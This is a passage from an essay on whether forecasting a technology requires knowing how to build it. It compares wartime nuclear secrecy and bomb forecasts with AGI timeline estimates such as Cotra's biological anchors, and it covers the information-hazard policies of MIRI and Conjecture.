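Calculating the number was also a step in designing the bomb, because they first had to choose pure uranium-235 over natural uranium, metal over a compound, and fast neutrons over slow ones. A reader who learned why they thought a bomb was feasible also learned which isotope to separate and roughly how much of it to collect.

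Frisch and Peierls noted that all the theoretical data were already public, but that perhaps nobody in Germany had connected them. They asked the government to keep their report secret because any rumour linking uranium separation to a bomb "may set a German scientist thinking along the right lines". Such a rumour would have been what Bostrom calls an idea hazard, because it would have been dangerous even without the report's figures.

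Their estimate of the critical mass was far too low. The modern value is about 46 kilograms, according to Reed. They had assumed that neutrons split uranium-235 nuclei much more readily than they do, which made their radius too small by a factor of about four and their mass too small by a factor of 77. Their 100,000 tubes would have needed about 15 months to produce a critical mass. Reed still judged their analysis "fundamentally sound" in *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024), and a uranium-235 bomb did destroy Hiroshima. They had written that separating enough uranium would take "several months" in the most favourable circumstances, but the bombing came more than five years after the memorandum.

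This is good evidence that forecasting requires knowing something about how to build the thing, at least when the forecast is about whether it can be built. Frisch and Peierls were right about feasibility, when better-known physicists were not, because they had worked out part of a design. That rough work was enough to show that a bomb was feasible, but not to give a good date for it. Their low estimate of the critical mass may have helped to start the work. Their memorandum led the British government to set up a committee on the bomb, and the committee's 1941 report strongly influenced the American programme.

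### The attempt to withhold results

Szilard had tried to arrange secrecy well before this. On 2 February 1939 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a group in Paris, that physicists might have to stop publishing if fission turned out to release neutrons. He promised to send a cable if they agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot that he was working on fission, but didn't mention secrecy. No cable came for weeks, so the Paris group assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea. In March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

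Szilard kept trying to delay publication. Fermi reluctantly agreed to hold back the Columbia papers, and leading British physicists offered their support. Under the plan, authors would still submit papers to journals, to keep the credit for being first, but the journals would not print them until it seemed safe. Cooperating laboratories would exchange copies privately.

Joliot refused. As Weart reconstructs it, he believed in open science, feared that rivals would publish first, and needed recognition to raise money for nuclear power. He had also seen an American news report that seemed to show the secret was already out, though the report was about a different, harmless effect.

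On 22 April the Paris group published an estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The paper made a chain reaction look likely, though it didn't explain how to build anything. In Britain, the physicist George Thomson decided to warn the government. In Germany, scientists wrote to the education ministry and the War Office. Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* reports that a group met on 29 April to set up the "Uranium Club", which coordinated German research on fission. Weart thinks the Paris paper may also have prompted Soviet scientists to write to their academy.

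This is the strongest evidence for the leak claim in the bomb's history. A single figure bearing on feasibility helped to start government research in at least two countries within weeks, even though it was too high. German physicists knew about fission and could have measured the neutrons themselves, so keeping the figure secret might have gained only months, though months mattered to people who expected a war.

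The results that physicists did withhold in 1940 were closer to a design. Fermi and a colleague measured carbon and found that it absorbs hardly any neutrons, so a reactor could use it to slow them down. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure. Fermi lost his temper, but the head of his department persuaded him to withhold it. German scientists later made their own measurement and wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never got enough of it. Weart suggests that publishing Fermi's figure could conceivably have changed the course of the war.

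Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, to hold back a paper that predicted the element now called plutonium. Turner hadn't realised that he had described the easiest route to a bomb. In June 1940 two Berkeley physicists published the first step of the same process, because they hadn't seen its connection to fission either. British scientists protested, and American physicists soon set up a committee to screen papers before publication.

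### Silence, a magazine story and an official history

The screening committee created a new clue by keeping nuclear papers out of journals. In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving in the army, noticed that recent foreign journals no longer carried them. He concluded that Western scientists were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, a short article for his birthday, the army released him in 1943, after Soviet intelligence had confirmed that the West had a nuclear project.

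Flyorov could draw this conclusion because physicists normally published such results quickly. He also had a personal reason to notice the silence, because he had helped discover that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, quotes a claim that the lack of any American response to this discovery helped convince the Soviets that there was a bomb project. The blog also suggests that the Americans may simply have been cool towards a country that had signed a pact with Hitler.

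Soviet physicists didn't learn how to build a bomb from the silence, and they already had the idea. A year before Flyorov, Maslov (1941) had argued in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR* for military work on uranium-235, relying on papers published mostly abroad. Flyorov's inference added a reason to think the work was worth funding, and Soviet spies were supplying better evidence for this. People have since cited nuclear secrecy in the dispute over the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's unpublished reasons for expecting AGI soon.

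Silence imposed by a censor can also be conspicuous. According to Flying Cars and Food Pills, a site on the history of science fiction, John W. Campbell, editor of *Astounding Science Fiction*, wrote to the author Cleve Cartmill on 16 August 1943 about Cartmill's proposal for a story on a "super-bomb". The story, "Deadline", appeared in the March 1944 issue and was set on another planet, but its bomb used uranium-235. Security agents from the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme building the real bomb, questioned both men. Campbell told them that the science came from published work and, by his account, argued that readers would notice if atomic stories suddenly vanished from the magazine.

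Agents had reason to worry that the story would draw attention to uranium separation. But a foreign physicist could learn little from it that wasn't already in the journals of 1939 and 1940, and a novelist's choice of weapon was much weaker evidence of a real project than the disappearance of Fermi's papers.

The bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945 proved that an atomic bomb could work, ending the doubt that had held back physicists and governments since 1939. Within a week the American government released the Smyth Report, an official history by the physicist Henry Smyth. It described the main ways of producing uranium-235 and plutonium but left out how the bombs worked, including the method of setting off a plutonium bomb. Other governments therefore learned which production methods were worth trying. The Soviet government had the report translated, but it is hard to say how much time this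 saved because its spies had already sent far more detailed information.

### Dating the Soviet bomb

For the next four years, American officials tried to forecast when the Soviet Union would have a bomb too. The problem looked unusually easy. They were watching one country, and the technology was one they had already built. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. The historian Michael Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, collected the forecasts, and these are some of the clearest:

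| Forecaster | When | Forecast date | What the forecaster knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Leslie Groves | September 1945 | 1952–55, at a peacetime pace | The whole American project, which he ran, and the supply of uranium |
| Leo Szilard | October 1945 | about 1951 | The physics of the chain reaction |
| General Leslie Groves | November 1945 | 1960–65, if the work was completely secret | As above |
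| Senator Arthur Vandenberg | December 1945 | late 1947 | Little about the technology |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | about 1951 | The physics, and how good Soviet physicists were |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | 1948 | 1952 or later | The Chicago laboratory, which he had directed |
| Central Intelligence Agency | September 1948 | mid-1953, or mid-1950 at the earliest | Very little from inside the Soviet Union |

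Groves knew more about building atomic bombs than anyone else in the table, and his forecast of November 1945 was the worst. Compton added that he wouldn't be surprised if the Soviets had no bomb before 1970. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the design of the bomb at Los Alamos, wrote in 1948 that the Soviets would take "a long time", and later called this "a bad guess". The CIA made its forecast less than a year before the Soviet test, and even its earliest date was about ten months too late.

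Gordin finds that people with more access to secret information tended to give later dates, and that earlier dates were more accurate. His examples are not a systematic sample, but he can explain much of the pattern. Physicists such as Bethe thought the hard part of the bomb was the physics, and they had met Soviet physicists who could do it. Groves thought the hard part was the industrial work. He also knew that an Allied trust controlled 97% of the world's known uranium, which most other forecasters didn't know. But few people had looked for uranium before the war, and it turned out to be fairly common.

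Groves was largely right about the obstacles. Uranium shortages and damaged industry delayed the Soviet project more than the physics did. But he hadn't allowed for Stalin's willingness to overcome those obstacles by impoverishing civilians and stripping factories from occupied countries. He also seems not to have accounted for Soviet spying, although he knew more about it than the other forecasters did.

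The case therefore counts against assuming that people who know how to build something can predict when somebody else will build it. It doesn't show that technical ignorance helps. Vandenberg guessed two years, which was about as close as Szilard's six, but within months he had changed his guess to no more than five. All these forecasters also knew that a bomb was possible, so none of them faced the question that had divided Fermi and Szilard.

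Forecasters agreed less than they appeared to. "Having the bomb" could mean understanding the physics, running a reactor, testing one device or owning a stockpile, so people who said "five years" often had different events in mind. Some of them repeated the figure year after year, so their predicted date kept getting later. Military services also tended to make forecasts that suited them. The Air Force, which would deliver nuclear weapons, expected a Soviet bomb soon, while the Navy thought it was further away.

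American officials did much better in 1964, when they announced China's first test a few weeks before it happened.

### The Nth Country Experiment

Also in 1964, the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, which designed American nuclear weapons, began the Nth Country Experiment to test how far a small team could get toward a bomb using public information. The name came from officials' worry about how many more countries might get the bomb. The laboratory asked physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb with a militarily significant yield, using only unclassified sources (Frank, 1967, *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment*). It started with David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished their doctorates. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year.

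They could ask a committee of laboratory staff for calculations and the results of imagined experiments, but only in writing. National Security Archive (2025), which published newly declassified records of the experiment, explains that the managers feared "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions" would show the team whether it was on the right track.

The team chose a plutonium bomb over a simpler uranium one, partly because it was a more interesting problem. They completed their design at the end of 1966, after about three person-years of work. A laboratory official told them that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", comparable to Hiroshima. But two Livermore physicists who reviewed the design wrote that the team was too confident in its predicted yield.

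This is strong evidence that by the 1960s the design was no longer much of a barrier to a capable team. But Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, since these were among the best quarter of new American doctorates. The rules also let them assume that somebody could make any material in any shape. A real country would have had to build a reactor and processing plants, for an estimated $60 million, and employ several hundred people to run them. It would also have needed engineers and technicians with practical skills that are hard to learn from documents.

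Dobson, Pipkorn and Selden named two advantages they had over the scientists at Los Alamos: they knew that a bomb could be built, and they could read twenty years of later research on explosives, reactors and nuclear physics. The experiment can't show how much each advantage helped. To measure the effect of knowing that a bomb was possible, the laboratory would have needed a second team that could read the same research but didn't know whether a bomb could be built, and by 1964 every physicist knew that it could.

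The team's report also contains two forecasts, one of them about when they would finish their own work. They kept expecting to finish in "a month or two", and wrote that they would have submitted an earlier design if they had known how long the final one would take. The laboratory had expected the whole experiment to last a year. The team's knowledge of the design didn't make them good at predicting when they would complete it.

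The other was about China. In December 1966 the team wrote that, if news reports of its tests were accurate, China might test a thermonuclear bomb, a much more powerful kind that uses fusion, within about a year. China did so in June 1967. In the same report the team said they saw no way to design a credible thermonuclear bomb without testing. One successful forecast could be luck, but it shows that people can have good reasons for a date without knowing how to design the bomb, if they know it is possible and can watch the builder's progress.

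### From uranium to software

The nuclear cases support the claim that forecasting requires knowing how to build much better when the question is whether anyone can build something than when it is how soon they will. Frisch and Peierls could answer the first question because a few measured quantities determined whether a chain reaction would grow. AI researchers have no comparable theory for calculating how much of any input a system needs before it can run a chemistry laboratory. A forecaster might therefore know a good deal about how to build AI and still be unable to do a calculation like Frisch and Peierls's.

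Forecasting the date may also be harder for AI than it was for the Soviet bomb. Gordin points out that the Americans had one rival and a finished example of the technology, whereas several companies are now competing to build AGI, each with its own secrets, and nobody can say exactly what it will be.

Leaked designs could matter more for software than for bombs. The Livermore team's drawings were useless to anyone without plutonium, and no improvement to them could have removed that need. Training a leading AI model also requires scarce equipment, but a better method can reduce the compute needed. A thief can also copy a trained model, which was impossible with a bomb.

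A lack of published papers probably reveals less in AI than it did in physics. Flyorov noticed that papers were missing because physicists had been publishing freely until 1940. AI companies routinely keep their methods secret for commercial reasons, so a rival learns little from the absence of papers on a promising technique. They also sell access to their models, so a rival can use the product and see that a capability is possible.

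## Dating AGI from the computing power of the brain

Since no theory gives the compute needed for AGI, some forecasters start from the human brain, the one working example of general intelligence. They estimate how much calculation a brain does and predict when computers will do as much at an affordable price. If this method works, a forecaster needs some neuroscience and data on computer prices, but does not need to know how to build AGI.

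The roboticist Hans Moravec used this method in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. Scientists understand the retina's calculations better than those of any other part of the brain, so he estimated how much computing power would do the retina's job and scaled that up to the whole brain. He got 10 trillion operations a second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, says supercomputers reached it in 2008, so the hardware forecast was very good.

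AGI did not arrive when the hardware did. Yudkowsky treats 2010 as Moravec's date for human-level AI, but several commenters on the essay objected. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, thought Moravec had expected AI's great effects between 2010 and 2030, with wide margins. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, found a passage about robots working alongside people "in half a century", or about 2038. If they are right, Moravec calculated when the hardware would exist and used his judgement to estimate how long people would then take to learn what to do with it.

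### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that supplied much of the money for AI safety research, asked its researcher Ajeya Cotra when human-level AI would arrive (Scott Alexander, *Biological Anchors*, 2022). Cotra chose to forecast "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Most of her critics have treated this as roughly the same as AGI.

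Moravec estimated the compute needed to run a brain. By 2020, developers built AI systems by training them, which means adjusting a neural network's parameters (its internal numbers) over an enormous number of examples. Cotra therefore estimated the compute needed to train a transformative system with 2020 methods. She considered several ways to count the compute that "trained" the human brain and used six as "anchors". Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* gives her median and weight for each anchor. The dates in the last column come from the simplified calculation below.

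| Anchor | What it counts | Operations | Weight | Affordable in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's calculations from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% | 2030 |
| Short horizon | Training a brain-sized network, with feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% | 2040 |
| Genome | Training a network with one parameter for each byte of the human genome | 10³³ | 10% | 2043 |
| Medium horizon | As for short horizon, with feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2047 |
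| Long horizon | As for short horizon, with feedback within about 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% | 2053 |
| Evolution | All the calculations of nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2063 |

Cotra kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that all six figures were much too low.

Cotra gave most of the weight to the three "horizon" anchors. For these, she assumed the finished network would do about as much calculation per second as a brain. She multiplied this by the amount of experience the network would need in training, which is the number of examples times the length of each. She estimated the number of examples with a scaling law, a formula fitted to earlier models. The length is the "effective horizon length", roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network made it better or worse. Feedback on predicting the next word of a text comes almost at once,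 but feedback on running a company might take months.

She then estimated when somebody could afford the training. She assumed that spending on the largest training runs would double every two years after 2025, that the price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years, and that better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three years. If the algorithmic halving takes 2.5 years, the three trends add up to 1/2 + 1/2.5 + 1/2.5 = 1.3 doublings a year, so the amount of training a company can afford grows about 2.5-fold each year.

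Suppose that in 2025 a company can afford the equivalent of 10²⁶ operations with 2020 algorithms. The medium-horizon anchor requires 3 × 10³⁴, or 300 million times as much, which is about 28 doublings. At 1.3 doublings a year, that takes nearly 22 years, until late 2046. This calculation leaves out two of Cotra's limits, which would push back the latest dates in the table. She capped spending at 1% of the largest country's GDP and expected prices to stop falling after a millionfold improvement.

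Cotra used probability distributions where this calculation uses single numbers. Her model put the chance of transformative AI at about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. In 2022 she moved her own median to 2040.

Cotra considered the horizon length her largest source of uncertainty. In the simplified calculation, a tenfold increase in the compute required delays the date by about 2.6 years. The horizon length could be anything from one second to a billion seconds, a range of nine factors of ten, so it could shift the date by about 23 years. To narrow that range, a forecaster would need to know how the system will learn, which is part of its design.

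Cotra (2020), in *Draft report on AI timelines*, asked readers not to share the work widely in a "low-bandwidth way", such as by posting its graphs on social media. She explained that it might contain errors and did not yet represent Open Philanthropy's view. She did not give the risk of helping someone build AGI as a reason, and a competent team would have found an estimate of the computation needed but very little about how to use it.

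### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky had already argued against confident dates in 2017, on grounds close to the requirement claim. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* was a reply to people who thought safety research could wait because AGI was decades away. Yudkowsky wrote that to know this, they would have to know which pieces of the puzzle were missing and how hard those pieces were to find, and that this kind of insight is "unlikely to be available until the puzzle is complete".

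One of the essay's examples is Wilbur Wright, who told his brother Orville in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away. They flew two years later. (*When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, from the website of a later book by Yudkowsky and a colleague, gives the figure as a thousand years, but Wilbur himself said fifty in a 1908 speech.) Wilbur knew more about designing aeroplanes than almost anybody, and his forecast was still wrong. But he also lacked important data when he made it. The brothers' 1901 glider had produced much less lift than they had calculated from published figures, and they got better figures from their own wind tunnel only that autumn.

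Yudkowsky used an inventor's bad forecast, along with Fermi's doubts about a chain reaction, to argue that people who don't see how to do something tend to call it decades away, and that it feels the same to them whether it is fifty years off or two. This claim is narrower than one about how often inventors are wrong, which a single bad forecast can't establish. Outsiders are in a worse position, because the date depends on what the best-informed team knows, and they may not know that the team exists.

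The essay also describes a conference panel whose members had mostly agreed that AGI was very far off. Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were confident AI could not do within two years. The panelists had spoken confidently about decades, but they found this question difficult. After a silence, two offered tentative answers. One answer was a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to. Programs were then scoring 50 to 60%. Within months a new one scored about 70%, which was still below the level the panelist had named.

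*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky's imaginary dialogue with Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others, examines forecasts based on the brain's computing power. AGI becomes possible when the available computing power reaches the amount required given what people then know about making AI. Forecasters can plot the available computing power, but they have no good measure of that knowledge and know almost nothing about how much computing power AGI would require with it. Yudkowsky thinks the brain doesn't help them estimate this requirement, because evolution built it by such different methods.

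He compared this with dating AGI from the brain's power consumption. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AGI for the year when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. People know enough about how brains and chips use energy to see at once that comparing their wattage is useless for this. They know much less about how brains and future AI systems use computation, so the equivalent mistake is harder to see.

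Yet Yudkowsky thought one could predict, without a design, that AGI would arrive eventually. Brains show that general intelligence is possible, and people keep working on the problem. As they learn more, R falls while H rises, so the two must meet at some point, even if nobody can plot R. Frisch and Peierls had no natural example to show that a bomb was possible.

The essay also cites "Platt's law", named after the writer Charles Platt, which holds that forecasters always put human-level AI thirty years ahead. Cotra's median forecast in 2020 was 2050, thirty years ahead. The match is suggestive, but a sound method would also produce a thirty-year forecast in some year.

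Yudkowsky allowed that a few researchers might do better because they knew what he called "Thielian secrets", after the investor Peter Thiel, meaning important truths that hardly anyone else has noticed. He gave "mixture of experts", which splits a network into specialised parts, as an example of a technique that might make Cotra's numbers obsolete. He said he would not have mentioned it if he thought it promising, because he did not want AGI to come sooner. Many leading models now use it. Mentioning it can't have done much harm, since Google researchers had been publishing papers on it for years, but people who try to withhold only the promising ideas may misjudge which ones those are.

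Others worried about revealing the dates. In December 2025, Yudkowsky asked in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* whether Open Philanthropy's long timelines had controlled its funding. One person replied by recalling a private talk in 2018, hosted by people close to the foundation. The hosts took short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality, because they expected that other organisations, if they heard, would decide AI was worth getting into and ignore the danger. The account is anonymous and doesn't name the event, but the hosts' fear fits what Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

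### The replies

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, replied to Yudkowsky in December 2021 that Cotra's argument did not depend on modern deep learning producing transformative AI, and that it allowed for new paradigms. Cotra had asked when one very expensive method would become affordable. If researchers find a cheaper one first, AGI will arrive sooner. Epoch AI likewise describes her answer as a "soft upper bound" on the date.

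Yudkowsky had anticipated this defence in the dialogue. A method that needs a lot of computing power gives an upper bound only if it works, and he suspected that models like GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, would not get much better. He was much too pessimistic, although developers have since changed how they train and run such models as well as making them bigger. He also conceded part of an objection that he had written for his imaginary opponents. If the brain's computing power is no guide to when AGI will arrive, that argument could not show that Cotra's date was too late. He therefore argued only that her estimate gave people very little information, and said that he had other reasons to believe AGI would come sooner.

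In the comments, the researcher Carl Shulman defended Cotra's emphasis on compute. He argued that hardware probably explained more of the progress, because computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of people working on AI by only a few orders. Christiano offered evidence from chess that hardware had mattered more than software. A modern program could have won the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's compute, while modern hardware would have cut the winner's computing costs by well over a thousandfold.

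But Christiano also pointed out that the result reverses if the goal is to play as well as the programs of 2015. Programs from 1995 could hardly reach that level on any amount of hardware, so better methods were essential. AGI resembles the 2015 goal more than the 1995 one, because no existing method has reached it. That supports Yudkowsky, although Cotra needed to assume only that methods would keep improving at a steady rate.

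One person, whose research Open Philanthropy had once funded, offered a more modest defence in reply to Yudkowsky's 2025 post, calling the approach the worst way of predicting timelines except for all the others. In 2020 most people assumed, with hardly any argument, that AGI was far away, so even a crude estimate could reasonably change somebody's mind.

### Laws, trends and conditional forecasts

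Apart from the anchors, Cotra's main inputs were trends, and Popper criticised forecasts based on them. In *The Poverty of Historicism* he distinguished laws, which hold everywhere and always, from trends, which last only as long as certain conditions do. For example, a population can grow for centuries and then stop growing within a decade. He called confusing the two the central mistake of historicism and blamed it on "a poverty of imagination", because historicists could not imagine what would make their favourite trend disappear.

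Masrani used this distinction against AI forecasts. Astronomers can predict from the law of gravitation that Halley's Comet will return in 2061, and climate scientists can rely on the physics of greenhouse gases, but AI forecasters have only trends such as Moore's law. Trends may not continue. For example, a child who is one foot tall at age one and two feet tall at age two will not be fifty feet tall at age fifty.

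Max Daniel argued that climate forecasts face the same difficulty. How climate change will affect people in 2100 depends on things nobody knows yet, such as how batteries and carbon capture will develop and what policies governments will adopt. Climate forecasters say what will happen if current trends continue. An AI forecaster can likewise estimate what computing power equal to a brain's will cost in a given year if Moore's law continues. Popper's argument allows such conditional forecasts, and Daniel thought they were enough for long-term planning.

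Both men cited the failed warnings of famine and collapse in *The Population Bomb* (1968) and *The Limits to Growth* (1972). Daniel thought such books showed what happens when people plan only around the parts of the future that seem predictable. Masrani thought they extended trends as if those trends were laws.

Daniel's conditional forecast is legitimate, but it is a forecast of the price of computation, not the date of AGI. To forecast that date, a forecaster also has to judge how likely the trend is to last and how much compute will be enough for AGI. Masrani objects only to extending trends arbitrarily far, so he too has to judge how long a given trend will last.

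Judging whether a trend will last takes some knowledge of the methods that sustain it. Moravec spent several chapters of his book on the technologies that might keep Moore's law going, which required him to understand how engineers make chips but not how to build a mind. The trend in algorithms is more closely tied to how to build AGI, because it continues only if researchers keep finding better ways to train AI.

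Without such knowledge, it is even harder to judge how much compute is enough. Cotra estimated that an artificial network would be about 2.5 orders of magnitude (roughly 300 times) less efficient than a brain, give or take a factor of ten. She relied on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. In *Open Thread 422* (2026), Alexander relays a reader's observation, from David Schneider-Joseph, that most of these comparisons had little to do with the AI algorithms of 2020 and would have given almost the same answer twenty years earlier or later. But Cotra's own model assumes that algorithms improve, so the estimate should depend on the methods available at the time, and one figure cannot be right for 2000, 2020 and 2040.

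### How the 2020 estimates look in 2026

Alexander returned to the subject in 2026 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, where he judged that Cotra was right about much of what her critics had disputed. AI improved mainly because companies built enormous data centres, and her estimates of spending and the price of computation were close. But he no longer found a median in the 2050s plausible.

He attributes most of the error to underestimating how quickly algorithms would become more efficient. He relies on John Crox, who in 2025 compared Tom Davidson's later version of the model with measurements collected by Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson had expected "effective compute", which is compute adjusted for better algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year. (This is faster than the 2.5-fold growth calculated above, presumably because Cotra expected spending to increase rapidly before 2025.) It actually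 grew 10.7-fold. Each year, companies had about 3.6 times as much compute as the year before and used it about 3 times as efficiently. Cotra and Davidson had expected efficiency to improve by only about 30% a year.

In the simplified calculation, raising only the rate of algorithmic progress, from 1.3-fold to 3-fold a year, moves the medium-horizon date from late 2046 to 2036. Growth of 10.7-fold a year moves it to 2033. When Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's more detailed model, the result was 2030.

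Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. She relied mainly on a 2020 paper by two OpenAI researchers, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They measured how much compute successive programs needed to label photographs as accurately as AlexNet, a program from 2012. By 2019 the best program needed 44 times less, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra lengthened this to between two and three years because she thought progress on such a narrow task would be faster than progress towards transformative AI. Later research found that progress on such tasks is slower, because matching an old result on an easy task leaves much less room for improvement than the most advanced systems have. Threefold progress a year means the requirement halves about every eight months, so even the 16-month figure would have been too long.

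The worst mistake was therefore in the input that depended most directly on AI methods. This somewhat supports the claim that forecasting a capability requires knowing how to build it. But Cotra lacked a better measurement of how quickly methods were improving, and she could have used one without knowing how any of the new methods worked. In 2022, with two more years of data, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she had assumed. He also criticised her for using single values for uncertain rates, which made the model overconfident. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those that many forecasters now consider most likely.

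The anchors seem to have mattered less. Alexander says that the highest and lowest roughly cancel out, and that keeping only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days would barely change the result. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) rejects this defence. It compares the anchors to an economist's growth forecast that gives a 10% chance to the return of Christ and another 10% to aliens sharing their technology. The two might cancel out, but a prime minister would still distrust the rest of the forecast. The essay sees a similar warning sign in the evolution anchor, where nematode worms account for more than 90% of the calculation.

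The same essay disputes Alexander's view that no new paradigm has interrupted the trends. From about 2024, developers got large gains by having models use more compute when answering a question, as well as in training. GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, while each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. The essay argues that this shift is exactly the kind of change Yudkowsky had said would upset Cotra's calculation. Alexander thinks it was too small to explain much of her error. A commenter under the essay agrees with him, because answers produced with this extra compute soon cost more than hiring a person.

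The person who defended the approach in 2025 instead thinks Cotra's date was too late mainly because she left out the help that AI would give to AI research before it became transformative. Davidson had added this to the model, which moved its median from 2053 to 2043. Alexander replies that such help had barely begun to have an effect by early 2026, so it can't explain why the trends had already exceeded her assumptions.

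Nobody can yet check these dates against the arrival of AGI. Alexander's evidence for the corrected date of 2030 is that it "matches the current vibes", so he is judging one forecast by its agreement with others. The growth rates are firmer evidence because they have been measured. They show that Cotra's trends continued, though Masrani had warned they might stop, and that algorithms improved much faster than she had assumed.

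## MIRI's unpublished reasons for expecting AGI soon

Cotra published her model, so others could see that her figure for algorithms was the weak one. In 2019 Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote an essay about an AI organisation whose forecast nobody could check this way. By her account, it claimed that AGI would probably arrive within 20 years and that many of its reasons were secret, because anyone who learned them could build AGI sooner. A colleague told her that the claim would make an excellent lie, since nobody could disprove it.

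If MIRI was right, its forecast that AGI would come soon required some knowledge of how to build it, and explaining the forecast would have revealed that knowledge. Taylor thought the people involved were more likely to be deceiving themselves than consciously lying.

She did not name the organisation. MIRI was an obvious candidate, because she worked there from 2015 to 2017 and it announced in 2018 that it would stop publishing most of its research. But a MIRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, replied that part of her description was not a fair summary of MIRI, and that it was unclear whether she meant it to be.

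### What MIRI and Conjecture kept private

Yudkowsky helped found MIRI, which for most of its history worked on "alignment", the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Nate Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside MIRI unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety.

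The policy covered research results and set no rule about forecasts. Soares gave no date for AGI. He wrote that the staff disagreed about timelines and that many people at MIRI were somewhat alarmed by the speed of recent progress in machine learning, which outsiders could also see.

One of Soares's reasons was that researchers can't easily tell where an idea will lead. MIRI was trying to clear up basic confusions about intelligence and alignment, and he said the results might resemble either interval arithmetic or probability theory. In interval arithmetic, a computer stores a lower and an upper bound for each number so that the user knows how large the rounding errors could be. This makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, and publishing a safety idea of that kind would not bring AGI closer. Probability theory alone can't sort photographs of cats, but the people who invented machine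 learning relied on it. A safety idea like that might help somebody build more capable AI five or ten years later.

Soares's other reasons were more practical. Researchers who feared that an idea might be dangerous tended to avoid thinking about it, and they reported thinking more freely in closed meetings whose contents nobody would share. Writing up half-formed ideas also took time, and he doubted that outsiders gained much from them. These reasons for privacy would have applied even if none of MIRI's discoveries could speed up AI. But he expected the policy to make it harder to recruit, get useful criticism and raise money.

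Soares also pointed out that MIRI's ideas would be less dangerous if existing methods were already close to AGI, because the ideas would have little time to influence how companies built it. He wanted a policy that would still be safe if AGI took much longer. The policy is therefore poor evidence that MIRI had secret reasons to expect AGI soon.

Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, published a policy in July 2022 for handling information that could "accelerate AGI timelines", which its staff expected to come across while working on alignment. They label every project secret, private or public, and share secret projects only with chosen individuals and private ones only with chosen groups. The version of the *Information Hazard Policy* on the company's website requires the people who know a secret to agree in writing before any of them shares part of it more widely. The coordinator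 who oversees the system must follow the same rule.

One reader objected that Conjecture had described a procedure without explaining how to decide which ideas are dangerous. Anthropic seems to leave more to judgement. According to a statement quoted in *What organizations other than Conjecture have (esp. public) info-hazard policies?*, it weighs the safety benefit of each release against the risk of speeding up AI, and formally reviews difficult cases.

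A researcher who had worked at Conjecture later proposed a strict test for calling an idea hazardous. There should be strong evidence that it advances AI more than a typical conference paper does, works on real systems at scale, isn't already known in the field, and has no use for safety. Another alignment researcher replied that this test would miss the beginnings of a new approach. By analogy, the first rockets would have performed much worse than the aeroplanes of their day, and for years would not have flown at all. On this view, some of the most hazardous work may be obscure theories of the brain that don't yet do anything impressive. The objection is reasonable, but without some demand for evidence, people could call almost any idea hazardous.

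MIRI has since given up most of the research its policy protected. Yudkowsky and Soares came to believe that their work on alignment had failed, and they knew of no alternative promising enough to pursue. MIRI also came to think that more candid discussion would improve humanity's chances. It turned to warning governments and the public, and in 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* describes the organization's work as a range of experiments in reducing the risk from superintelligence, with a preference for approaches nobody else is trying. Conjecture still has its policy on its website. In 2023 it began promoting "cognitive emulation", a plan to build AI systems whose reasoning people can follow.

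### Taylor's account

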